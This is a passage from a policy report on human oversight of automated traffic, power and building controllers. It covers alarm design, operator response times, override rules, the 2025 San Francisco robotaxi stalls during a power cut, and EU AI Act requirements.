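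To catch errors that the operator and the controller both make, a city could require desk staff to check a camera feed, rather than an explanation, in a random one in twenty cases where the operator agreed with the controller. If operators agreed with the controller on 300 alerts a day, that would mean 15 extra checks.

### Displaying confidence

Confidence figures are meant to help operators decide when to look more closely, but the results so far conflict. In the experiments described earlier, some pilots rejected all low-confidence advice, while students used confidence labels without becoming more accurate overall. The students also decided more slowly and reported more workload when the label showed lower confidence.

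The format of a confidence figure doesn't seem to explain why it sometimes fails to help. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* cites two experiments in which an aid helped people decide whether a picture contained more blue or more orange dots. The aid expressed its certainty as a rating, as odds such as 39 to 1, or as a percentage, and none of these formats helped. The paper also cites benefits from alarms with several grades of warning. *Engaging with AI* (2025) reports that people who saw the AI's confidence followed the AI more when it was right and less when it was wrong.

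Palod and colleagues cite research by Zhang and others that suggests why the benefit is limited. Confidence scores helped people adjust their trust but did not improve their decisions, because people couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones with the same score. An operator who sees a score of 80 per cent can expect about one such decision in five to be wrong, but can't tell which one.

For a signal controller, even an informative label would rarely justify an override by itself. Suppose the controller labels a tenth of quarter-hours as low-confidence, and half of all faults occur in them. If 1 per cent of all quarter-hours are faulty, then 5 per cent of the low-confidence ones are, which is well below the 20 per cent threshold in the earlier example. An operator who sees the label should therefore check the camera rather than override. The middle grade of a scale such as SPOT's TRUST,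 WATCH and INTERVENE could sensibly mean the same thing. But with sixty junctions the label would appear 576 times a day, so the desk should probably show it only when an alert has already fired.

Engineers should check the controller's stated certainty against results before displaying it. If the controller was right in only 70 per cent of the decisions it marked as 90 per cent certain, the figure would encourage overreliance.

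### Telling operators when their trust is misplaced

A system could also monitor the operator's *calibration*, meaning how well their trust matches the automation's actual reliability, and warn them when their trust is too high or too low. *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) tested such warnings on people who accepted or rejected automated advice about uninhabited vehicles. When their trust was poorly calibrated, they saw a message telling them to take their time and check the display carefully.

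The messages did not make people more accurate. They also did not add to the benefit of a more transparent display, which by itself improved accuracy, made decisions faster and reduced perceived workload. One plausible reason is that "check carefully" doesn't specify what to look for. A message such as "compare the detector count with the camera" might work better, but the experiment did not test one.

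A control room would also have trouble deciding when to send the message. *Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment* proposes detecting misplaced trust from people's behaviour. One sign might be a traffic operator dismissing ten alerts in a row without checking a camera. But if most alerts are false, all ten dismissals could have been correct.

Feedback about outcomes would avoid this difficulty. An engineer could review recordings of twenty alerts a week and tell the operator which were real. At five minutes each, this would take 100 minutes. The reanalysis described earlier linked such feedback to better joint decisions, but it did not study traffic operators.

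### Alerting operators only to exceptions

A control desk can also be set up to alert the operator only when something looks wrong. This saves attention for the cases that need it, provided that alerts are few and mostly true. Refineries and chemical plants have decades of experience with alarms that are too frequent or often false.

Guidance from the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) describes an alarm as a signal of a problem that requires the operator to act. By that standard, a message such as "green extended by 20 seconds" should not be an alarm. An *alarm flood* begins when alarms arrive faster than the operator can handle them, for example at more than ten in ten minutes, and ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes.

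The main British guide to alarms is *Alarm Systems* (fourth edition, 2024), publication 191 of the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA). According to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, the guide's benchmarks are an average of no more than one alarm every ten minutes in steady operation and fewer than ten alarms in the first ten minutes after a major upset.

Many plants have far exceeded these targets. The Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) compares the recommended 144 alarms a day with averages of 1,200 in oil and gas, 1,500 in petrochemicals and 2,000 in power generation. Peaks reached 180 to 350 alarms in ten minutes. After one incident, Esso's investigators counted 8,500 alarms in a 12-hour shift, according to Human Factors 101. OE Digital's *Cause for alarm* reports that during an alarm flood, operators effectively abandon the system and acknowledge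 alarms without looking at them. The same article cites evidence that a small number of alarm points cause half of all alarms, so repairing or resetting a few of them can help a great deal.

The invented traffic alert would fire 337 times a day, more than twice as often as the benchmark allows. The strict version in the earlier table would fire about 99 times a day, within the limit, but it would miss 27 per cent of faults instead of 10 per cent. Unexpected events need separate treatment. If a power failure disabled 30 signals and each produced two alerts, the operator would face 60 at once. A single message reading "power lost at 30 junctions" would be far more useful. *Why is alarm management an issue?*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, also requires that operators have enough time to carry out the response before conditions get worse.

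On stretches of English motorway without a hard shoulder, radar detects stopped vehicles and alerts a control room. In December 2022, ORR, the rail and road regulator, reported that between 63.8 and 83.5 per cent of alerts were false, depending on the region, although the specification allowed no more than 15 per cent. The system also detected only 59.6 to 79.6 per cent of stopped vehicles, short of its 80 per cent target (Huseyin, 2022, *Safety targets being missed on smart motorways, ORR finds*). The regulator warned that false alerts created extra work for operators and could reduce their confidence.

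National Highways, which runs the motorways, then changed the software. In tests on three schemes, ORR reported false-alert rates of 1 to 10 per cent and detection rates of 91 to 97 per cent. Both rates had improved, so the engineers had done more than make the alert stricter. Such tests compare alerts with 24 hours of camera footage from each scheme, according to Highways Magazine's *SVD performance worsening, new data suggests*. Highways Magazine's *Stopped vehicle detection hits target but 85% of testing data unusable* reports that in one round covering 21 schemes, testers left out 3,286 of 3,850 alerts because they couldn't verify them. If the excluded alerts were also the difficult cases, the published rates overstate the system's performance.

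IBI Group's *Stationary Vehicle Detection System (SVD) Monitoring* (2016), written for the motorway operator, estimated that an early version of the system could repay its cost, but only if control rooms had the staff to respond promptly to its alerts. It also proposed formal procedures and an alert sound that staff could tell apart from the room's other alarms.

### Running the controller without letting it act

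Before a new controller takes over, a city can do a shadow run, in which the new controller receives live data and the city records what it would have done while the existing controller keeps running the signals. Operators can see how often the new controller makes strange choices before they rely on it, and engineers can count how many alerts it would produce in an ordinary week.

The method works less well for signals than for software that only classifies. If the new controller would end a green light after 30 seconds but the existing one holds it for 50, the queues from then on are those the existing controller produced, so engineers need a simulator to estimate the queues under the new one. Forecasts of how many vehicles will arrive from outside the area are easier to check because they depend much less on the signals.

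Detecting rare failures also takes a long trial. If a controller makes no dangerous choice in 30 days, the true rate could still be as high as one every ten days, at 95 per cent confidence. A trial of that length is unlikely to include an unusual event such as a bridge closure.

A shadow run also doesn't show how operators will behave once the controller has authority. In medicine, *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool* has a similar limitation. It measured how accurately software found prostate cancer in biopsy images, and acknowledges that the results don't show how pathologists would accept, change or reject the software's output.

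A later stage could let operators see the new controller's suggestions and choose whether to use them. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes a tool of this type, GridOptions, in a power-grid control room. It offers several plans for relieving overloaded lines, and the operators keep full control. Traffic-signal operators could review changes to timing plans this way, but not each green light. Both stages require staff time and delay any benefit to drivers until the controller starts to act.

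### Practising manual control and planting faults

Bainbridge argued that operators who rarely intervene can lose the skill to do so. A city could schedule regular sessions in which operators run a few junctions by hand in a simulator, or load a fixed-time plan on the street at a quiet hour. It could also add unexpected faults and record how many the operators catch.

The best evidence on planted errors comes from experiments in which researchers deliberately gave radiologists wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which made the product look credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5 per cent when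 it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the rate fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent.

Experience gave better protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine doctors read brain scans with and without AI findings. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, the share of scans rated as unremarkable fell from 63.3 to 23.3 per cent among inexperienced readers but stayed at 63.3 per cent among very experienced ones. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* also found that wrong AI estimates affected trainee radiologists less in the later years of their training. The results on experience conflict enough that a city shouldn't assume its senior operators are immune to overreliance.

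The experiments show that planted errors can reveal overreliance. None of them tested whether the doctors resisted wrong advice better afterwards, so we can't conclude that planted errors also reduce overreliance.

Planting faults to test signal operators is safest in a simulator. On a live desk, an operator who responded to a false reading might override a controller that was working properly. The software would have to reveal the test before the override took effect and withdraw the test at once if a real incident occurred. Too many planted faults could also teach operators to expect trouble. If real faults occurred about once every two days and managers planted three a day, six out of seven faults would be artificial.

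Managers should be careful about judging individuals on the results. An operator who misses 4 of 20 planted faults has a measured miss rate of 20 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be from 6 to 44 per cent. Pooled results from the whole control room would be more reliable, and could show whether a new display has made operators less watchful.

### Comparing the practices

The table lists the people who took part in the studies above, most of whom had never worked in a control room.

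| Practice | Error it addresses | Source of the evidence | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge before seeing advice | Overreliance caused by anchoring | Members of the public | Better first judgements, but no clear gain once wrong advice appeared |
| Reasons for and against | Overreliance on one-sided arguments | Members of the public | Fewer wrong answers accepted, but possibly by chance |
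| Explanations on request | Overload from unwanted explanations | Air traffic controllers, in interviews only | Several wanted it; may leave shared errors unchecked |
| Displayed confidence | Overreliance and underreliance | Students, pilots and other participants in experiments | Mixed |
| Feedback on trust | Overreliance and underreliance | Participants in one laboratory experiment | No benefit |
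| Alerts only for exceptions | Faults missed among routine information | Industrial and motorway control rooms; students for the effect of false alarms | Depends on alerts being few and mostly true |
| Shadow run | Reliance on a controller before its faults are known | Argument alone | Untested for overreliance |
| Manual practice | Loss of skill | Argument alone | Untested here |
| Planted faults | Overreliance that nobody has noticed | Radiologists and other doctors | Reveal overreliance; no evidence that they reduce it |

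## Authority, time and safe fallback states

An operator who correctly judges that a controller is wrong may still be unable to prevent the harm. Suppose the signals are holding up buses at eight in the morning, and only a manager who starts work at nine may pause the controller. The buses will run late for an hour, however good the operator's display is. The operator also can't prevent the harm if it is over before they can act, or if the city has no safer way to run the signals.

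### How much time an operator has

Let H be the time from a fault to the harm it causes. Let R be the time the operator needs to notice the fault, understand it and act, including any delay before the fallback state takes effect. The operator can prevent the harm only if R is shorter than H. The times in the table are invented.

| Fault | H | Notice | Understand | Act | R | Can a person prevent the harm? |
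|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal holds one green for an empty road | 20 s | 10 s | 30 s | 60 s | 100 s | No |
| Signal skips a side street cycle after cycle | 10 min | 4 min | 1 min | 2 min | 7 min | Yes |
| Heating goes down while people are in the building | 30 min | 10 min | 5 min | 20 min | 35 min | Only with an earlier warning |
| Controller drops too little load as grid frequency falls | 2 s | 10 s | 30 s | 10 s | 50 s | No |
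| Controller keeps cutting off the same feeder line | 60 min | 15 min | 10 min | 5 min | 30 min | Yes |

The building differs from the other cases because its heating responds slowly, so an alarm that sounds when the room gets cold comes too late. If the software compares the heating schedule with the room bookings, it can warn staff as soon as the heating goes down in a booked room. This cuts the time needed to notice the problem to zero and R to 25 minutes.

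The two feeder rows show that one system can need both kinds of oversight. The first cuts come too fast for anyone to approve, but a person has time to decide which neighbourhoods stay without power for the next hour.

Where R is longer than H, engineers have to set limits beforehand, such as a maximum red time for pedestrians or a list of clinics that must keep their supply, and let the software enforce them. People still make these decisions, but months earlier and without knowing the conditions on the day. Sharma and Pursiainen argue that more autonomy is acceptable only where people can monitor a system, interrupt it and take over in time, except in tasks such as emergency load shedding.

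### Who may stop a controller

*Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (Mushkani, 2025) proposes rules that give three levels of authority the power to stop automated control of electricity, buildings and traffic signals.

| Level | Who decides | Grounds | Longest duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator stop | Duty engineer | Immediate risk to safety or to the system | 4 hours |
| Municipal pause | Designated city official | A measure of equity, accessibility or service quality crosses its threshold | 72 hours |
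| Civic hold | Standing board that includes community members | Serious, persistent or systemic harm | 30 days |

Any resident may request an override, but only the official or the board can grant a pause or a hold. An operator may act before the evidence is complete if immediate harm is plausible. A civic hold also requires public notice and a plan to fix the problem.

Under these rules, an operator who sees traffic signals delaying buses probably can't stop the controller, because late buses are not an immediate danger. The city official can stop it, so a city that adopted the scheme would need someone with that authority on call during the morning peak. The city would also have to decide what happens if a four-hour stop expires at night before the fault is fixed.

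One of the measures that can trigger a pause is a disparity ratio:

D = (harm to a group ÷ its baseline) / (harm to everyone else ÷ their baseline)

In load shedding, the harm is the electricity customers wanted but didn't get, and the baseline is their demand. If customers with medical needs lose 12 per cent and everyone else loses 10 per cent, D is 1.2, which is Mushkani's suggested threshold. The other suggested triggers are 30 minutes of lost accessibility in a day, a service-quality target, and a predicted hazard rate of one in 10,000 hours. That last rate is about one event in 14 months, so an operator could only get it from a model.

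When a measure crosses its threshold, the system moves to a fallback state that engineers have tested in drills and simulations. For electricity, a fixed list of responses replaces machine learning, and power cuts rotate among customers, with clinics and lifts exempt. Buildings stay between 20 and 24 °C while people are inside, with carbon dioxide below 1,000 parts per million and no night-time reduction while vulnerable groups are present. Traffic signals switch to a fixed-time plan with a walk phase in every cycle, a red light of at most 60 seconds for pedestrians, and priority for buses on chosen routes.

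City staff and community organisations would rehearse all this before launch and review incidents afterwards. A steering group with similar members helped Mushkani choose the measures and fallbacks but did not endorse any of the numbers.

The paper also offers a proof that D stays within 1.2 over the whole period if the fallback keeps it at or below 1.2 at every step, but this is not true in general. Suppose both groups want 10 megawatt-hours (MWh) in one hour, and the fallback withholds 6 from the protected customers and 5 from the others, which puts D at the 1.2 cap. In the next hour nothing is withheld, and the protected customers use 10 MWh while the others use 30. Over the two hours, the protected customers lose 30 per cent of their demand and the others 12.5 per cent, so D is 2.4. The guarantee holds if the two groups' demand rises and falls in proportion. Otherwise the software has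 to check the running total as well as each step.

### Three simulations of the Right-to-Override

Mushkani simulated a day of electricity shortage, a community centre on a cold evening, and a grid of 16 junctions.

| Simulation | Measure | Without override | With override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Disparity ratio | 5.61 | 0.69 |
| | Undelivered to protected customers | 49.72 MWh | 14.22 MWh |
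| | Undelivered to other customers | 26.78 MWh | 62.29 MWh |
| Community centre | Hours of discomfort for older visitors | 2 | 0 |
| | Energy use | 6,920.5 kWh | 6,997.5 kWh |
| Junctions | Median pedestrian wait | 90.4 s | 55.9 s |
| | Mean vehicle delay | 48.2 s | 54.2 s |
| | Mean deviation from planned gap between buses | 1.59 min | 0.87 min |

The building result is the easiest to accept. The original schedule turned the heating down at 20:00, although older people stayed until 22:00. Keeping them warm took about 1 per cent more energy.

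In the electricity simulation, the total shortage stayed the same, so every megawatt-hour the protected customers gained came from the other customers, whose losses more than doubled. For those other customers, the disparity ratio is 1/0.69, or about 1.45. This is above the 1.2 threshold, so a rule that protected both groups equally would have triggered again in the opposite direction. The paper's figures imply that the other customers' total demand was about three times that of the protected group. A cap of 1.2 in both directions would therefore have left the protected customers 17 to 22 MWh short, instead of 14.

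A city may well want to go further, since losing power is worse for someone on a home ventilator than for someone watching television. If it does, it should state how much priority it gives these customers. A one-sided cap on D would also permit a plan that put the whole shortage on everyone else.

Whether the trade was worthwhile at the junctions depends on how many people walk. The mean pedestrian wait fell by 48.2 seconds. If each vehicle carries 1.5 people, its six extra seconds add nine person-seconds of waiting, so total waiting falls if there is at least one pedestrian for about every five vehicles. The median pedestrian wait of 55.9 seconds is puzzling, because people who arrive at random during a red of at most 60 seconds should wait no more than 30 seconds on average. Perhaps the fallback ran only part of the time, or the figure covers more than one crossing.

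All the customers, visitors and vehicles were synthetic, and Mushkani presents the results as estimates of relative effects, not forecasts for a real city. The experiments also reveal little about human oversight. In effect, they compare two ways of running each system, so they can't show whether an operator with the power to override would use it at the right moment. Thresholds triggered the fallback in the electricity and traffic cases. In the community centre, staff had to report that people were still inside, and the simulation assumed they would.

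A municipal pause or civic hold must cite a measure that has crossed its limit, so a harm that nobody measures can't justify one. The bus driver who calls to report that the lights keep skipping their turn could prompt a request, but the official couldn't grant it without a matching measurement.

### The San Francisco power cut

A power cut in San Francisco showed what happens to driverless taxis when authority, time and safe fallback states are all inadequate. Although this evidence doesn't concern traffic signals, the taxi company's remote staff were doing the job of operators who approve decisions one at a time.

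On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation left nearly a third of the city without electricity, and many traffic signals went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car may send a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it can proceed, and wait for the reply. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company adopted these checks out of caution in its early days, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. This time the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but they sent so many requests that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in streets that were already congested.

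Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to California's utilities regulator that some signals were out by noon, requests rose well above normal at about 5 pm, and the company suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of needing outside help. Some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and more than 96 per cent ended with the car driving on by itself.

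The San Francisco County Transportation Authority and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) both reported more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. That is nearly twice the number of Waymo cars in the area, so the figure appears to count stops, not cars.

SFCTA reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called the company's emergency hotline 31 times and that one of them spent 53 minutes on hold. The dispatchers could recognise the problem without a better display, but they needed someone who could move the cars, and only Waymo could direct its fleet.

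Firefighters could move a stalled car by hand, and emergency crews did this twice. State agencies hold most of the power to regulate the service, so the city could not order a pause on its own. KQED reported that the mayor asked the state for tighter rules after another traffic breakdown on 4 July 2026.

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, blamed the company's operational management rather than the software in the cars (Fortune, 2025). The timing supports his view, since signals had been out for about five hours when the requests surged, and managers then took almost an hour to suspend the service.

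Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a whole region as blacked out, and its director of product management told ABC7 News that cars there no longer need to contact an assistant at a dark signal (*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, 2026). One decision about a region, together with a rule that engineers wrote beforehand, replaces thousands of separate approvals, but nobody gives a second opinion when a car misjudges a particular junction.

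### How many systems one person can supervise

By February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars (Waymo, 2026). Whether that is enough depends on how many cars need help at once.

Suppose an assistant takes 30 seconds to answer a request and each car asks once an hour. The assistants are busy 36 per cent of the time, and a car rarely waits long. Now suppose a blackout affects 800 cars, and each asks for confirmation after every three minutes of driving. Even if the assistants ignore the rest of the fleet, they can answer only 140 requests a minute, so each car gets an answer once every 5.7 minutes. It drives for three of those minutes and stands still for the other 2.7, so nearly half of the 800 cars are blocking the road at any moment.

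Outsiders can't do this calculation with real numbers. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, says that all seven companies the office questioned refused to disclose how often their cars need help. The report also criticises connection delays, which for Waymo average 150 milliseconds one way to assistants in the United States and 250 to those overseas. Such delays could matter a great deal to someone steering a car remotely, but they make little difference when a car waits minutes in a queue for a yes-or-no answer.

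Alerts from traffic signals also queue. If they arrive at random and some take longer to handle than others, the average wait before one operator looks at an alert is roughly

W = S × ρ / (1 − ρ)

where S is the average time an alert takes and ρ is the share of the operator's time that alerts fill. The sixty junctions in the earlier example produce an alert about every 4.3 minutes. If each takes three minutes to handle, ρ is 0.70 and the average wait is seven minutes. With thirty junctions, ρ is 0.35 and the wait is only 1.6 minutes. Two operators who share all sixty junctions do better still, with an average wait of about 25 seconds, because whoever is free takes the next alert.

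This wait counts towards R. In the first table, the operator had three minutes to spare when dealing with the skipped side street. With the same skill and display, an operator with thirty junctions would usually still be in time, but one with sixty would usually be too late.

In a power failure the alerts arrive together, so averages are no guide. If thirty signals fail at once and the operator handles them one at a time, taking three minutes each, the last one waits 87 minutes. The operator needs a single command that puts the whole group into a fallback state. The order of repairs can matter too. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford Law School, some of the stranded robotaxis were blocking others, which is hard to resolve if remote staff treat each car as independent. Queues at neighbouring junctions can block each other similarly.

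### Designing the fallback state

Waiting for confirmation is a sensible fallback for one car at one junction, but when hundreds of cars do it during a blackout, they block ambulances. A city should therefore test a fallback across many junctions at once, since a fixed-time plan that works at one junction could send traffic to the next faster than that junction can clear it.

The fallback should also not depend on whatever has failed. A fixed-time plan works when detectors break but not when the power is out. During the San Francisco power cut, police officers had to direct traffic by hand. Waymo's fleet-wide fallback was to suspend service, have the cars pull over, and return them to depots in waves, but the power cut had also hit Waymo's facilities that afternoon.

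*Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reported that the company suspended service again in November 2026, when several cars got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams. Suspending the service is a blunt measure that keeps more cars from driving into the water but does nothing for those already there. Similarly, pausing a traffic signal controller stops it from making a queue worse, but someone still has to clear the queue.

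A fallback must also remain tolerable for as long as the pause lasts. A plan written for term-time mornings could work for a four-hour pause, but a 30-day pause might run into the school holidays, which the plan wasn't written for.

### Voluntary and imposed handovers

A controller may also take or return control without waiting for the operator to decide. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, tested whether it matters who makes that decision. At the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory, 24 aviators used a desktop simulation with four simultaneous tasks: watching warning lights, answering radio calls, tracking a moving target and managing fuel. Software estimated their workload. When the workload was too high or too low, one version of the software suggested automating a task or handing it back, and the other made the change without asking.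 With the second version, the aviators could not switch the automation on or off themselves.

The simulation froze at intervals to test how well participants understood the situation, on a scale from 0 to 1. They averaged 0.85 on a sparse display and 0.82 on a more detailed one when handovers were voluntary, but 0.70 and 0.57 when handovers were imposed. They also did much better at the radio task with voluntary handovers. Overall workload did not differ significantly.

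Part of the gain in understanding may be memory. One question was about which tasks had been automated in the previous round, and people who had made the switch themselves would know. Participants did slightly worse with voluntary handovers on questions about the system's immediate state, such as which lights were on.

Vogl and colleagues also treat reduced monitoring of automated tasks as a sign of well-placed trust. But the automation scored only about 80 per cent on most tasks, so reduced monitoring could equally be a sign of overreliance.

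The result still gives designers a reason to avoid handing an operator a junction without warning. If a controller detects that its sensors have failed, it could load the fixed-time plan at once, making the signals safe within seconds, and prompt the operator to take over when ready. The Army experiment did not test this arrangement, which works only where the fallback can run for a while without a person.

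### Who answers for an override

People can do harm when they intervene. The Markey report cites federal investigators' finding that a Waymo car relied on wrong information from a remote assistant and passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended. The companies had all assured Senator Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice.

Long pauses can also cause large total delays. If an override adds six seconds to each vehicle's journey, as in Mushkani's simulation, and 50,000 vehicles a day use the area, a 30-day hold adds 2,500 vehicle-hours of travel time. Mushkani warns that people might use overrides strategically. For instance, residents might request repeated pauses to keep traffic off their own street.

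Sharma and Pursiainen observe that automated decisions blur responsibility among designers, operators and infrastructure owners. Comparing R with H helps separate their responsibilities. If the harm came faster than anyone could respond, the people who set the limits should answer for it. If the operator had time to act but no permission, whoever withheld permission is responsible. Blaming the operator is fair only if they had the time, the authority, a working fallback and enough information to see that they should use it.

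Companies may accept less responsibility than this. At the San Francisco hearing, Waymo's incident-response manager took "full responsibility for the communication gaps", which is narrower than responsibility for the delayed ambulance.

Mushkani's rules require a public notice, a log and a report after every override, and they favour reviews that look for causes rather than blame. This makes overrides traceable, but an operator who leaves a faulty controller running has no paperwork to complete. On a busy shift, doing nothing becomes the easier choice, even when the chance of a fault is above the intervention threshold. A city could reduce that bias by having the software log dismissed alerts and reviewing a sample of them alongside the overrides.

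## What law and standards require

A control room that reviews dismissed alerts voluntarily can stop at any time. In the European Union, the 2024 AI Act will make some oversight compulsory. It sets strict requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk, including some of the software that controls traffic, water and energy.

The Act divides the duties between a *provider*, which develops an AI system and puts it on the market, and a *deployer*, which uses it. For a signal controller, the supplier would usually be the provider and the city would be the deployer. The Act calls both "operators", but in this report an operator is the person on duty.

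### What suppliers and cities must do

Under Article 13 of the AI Act, as shown in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the provider must make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions that describe the system's purpose, accuracy, limits and foreseeable risks. For example, a signal controller's instructions might explain that engineers trained it on data from term-time weekdays and that it counts vehicles but not passengers. An operator who knew how limited the training data was would be warier of the controller during a bridge closure, and the city could ask how a system that doesn't count passengers would affect its buses.

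The instructions only have to cover features that help explain an output "where applicable", so a supplier whose controller has none could argue that it has nothing to describe.

Article 14 deals with oversight. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies
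- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse an output
- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state

Awareness of automation bias is a modest demand, because operators who have taken a course on it may still accept wrong decisions. The last two abilities also have to be adapted to traffic signals. An operator can't reverse a green light that has already ended. A signal that halts isn't safe, so the stop command has to load a fallback state.

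Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A city would struggle to show that it had met this duty if its operator had to wait for a manager to arrive before overriding the controller.

### Which controllers count as high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including safety components in the management of road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are part of a set on how to apply such categories. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

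According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a summary of the draft by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, the deployer must also be a "critical entity", a status that authorities assign under a separate directive on resilience. Two cities could therefore run identical controllers and have different duties. A city need not tell its supplier that it has this status, but it can write the high-risk requirements into their contract.

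The table gives some of the European Commission's draft examples.

| What the AI system does | High-risk? | Commission's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Monitors traffic and adjusts the lights | Yes | Directly affects road safety |
| Analyses traffic flow without triggering changes | No | Provides insight only |
| Acts as a pressure sensor in the drinking-water supply | Yes | Meets the definition of a safety component |
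| Predicts when gas pipelines need maintenance | No | Separate safety systems keep working |
| Patrols a heating plant as a robot | No | Can detect danger but not act on it |
| Detects anomalies to support decisions on grid stability or shutdown | Yes | Supports critical functions |
| Warns a grid control centre of a coming outage | No | One precaution among several, and staff take the action |

The last two rows are hard to tell apart because both systems look for problems on the grid and leave the decision to people. The Commission's reasoning is also inconsistent about systems that a city could do without. It counts software that spots heavy loads on weak bridges as a safety component, even though it acknowledges that staff could manage the bridges without it. Yet it excludes traffic analytics partly because traffic systems can function without them.

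The examples leave out two of the controllers described earlier. Software that sheds electrical load would probably qualify, because its failure could black out a region. A controller that heats one university building probably wouldn't, because Annex III covers the supply of heating, not a customer's use of it.

### A controller that only retimes signals

Suppose a supplier sells a controller as an efficiency tool. It changes only the order and length of green lights, while separate equipment enforces the minimum green and the all-red interval and blocks conflicting greens. Under the Commission's draft, the controller would be high-risk because it adjusts the lights. But the draft came out in May 2026, before legislators changed the definition of a safety component in July.

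Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a component qualifies as a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure endangers them. A new Article 6(1a) excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of matters such as performance optimisation and service efficiency. ERTICO, a European partnership for intelligent transport, describes performance optimisation as explicitly excluded. However, Article 6(1b) still covers any system whose failure would endanger health and safety, so a controller described as an efficiency tool may still be covered.

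On a narrow reading, this controller is not a safety component, because the separate equipment prevents collisions between conflicting streams and the controller's worst failure is a long queue. On a broad reading, a long queue is dangerous enough to make the controller a safety component. In another draft example, about signals that give some road users priority, the Commission lists gridlock and obstructed ambulances among the possible results of a malfunction. The stalled robotaxis in San Francisco obstructed and delayed an ambulance.

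The broad reading seems more convincing for a controller that runs sixty junctions, because it can block a whole district, while the narrow one is more plausible for a single quiet junction with a maximum red time. If a controller can also shorten the all-red interval, as the one planned for Petrie in Queensland will, its failure could directly cause a crash. Such a controller would be hard to treat as only an optimiser under EU law.

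Google's Green Light would probably fall outside the high-risk class because it only sends suggestions to engineers. But a supplier couldn't avoid the rules just by adding an "approve" button. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, a system's intended purpose determines its classification under the Commission's draft, and human involvement does not rule out the high-risk class.

The final guidelines may settle some of this. Secure Privacy, a compliance company, reports that the consultation closed on 23 July 2026 and that the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year.

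### Later deadlines and unfinished standards

The duties for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The July amendments moved the date to 2 December 2027 but left Articles 13, 14 and 26 unchanged. For AI in products covered by EU safety legislation, the duties apply from 2 August 2028.

Systems already in use get more time. If a city installs a controller in November 2027, it and the supplier have until 2 August 2030 to comply, because the controller is for a public authority. A private company that installs a high-risk system in the same month has no deadline unless the design later changes significantly. The exemption also covers further units of the same model sold after the deadline. It is unclear whether retraining a controller on new traffic data would count as a significant change, although retraining could alter every decision the controller makes.

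Legislators cited missing standards as one reason for the delay. A *harmonised standard* is a technical document that turns legal duties into specific requirements, and a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the law. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management.

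The standard on human oversight is still a draft. The table of contents of *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from Germany's standards institute DIN, covers several of the problems described earlier. It has headings for the time available to react, cases where real-time intervention is technically infeasible, overload, and the transition to a safe state. It separates continuous monitoring from intervention after an alert and from later review. The clause on testing for automation bias takes up less than a page, which leaves little room for a detailed method.

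Public comment on the draft closed on 7 October 2026, and DIN charges at least €105.20 for a copy. In late November, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness in how these standards are written.

### Mistaken assumptions about human oversight

Even a complete standard would depend on people being able to oversee the system. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, questions whether they can in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The paper lists assumptions that the EDPS considers too optimistic, including that a system will hand over control when it meets something unusual, that operators have the authority and means to override it, and that they know what to do.

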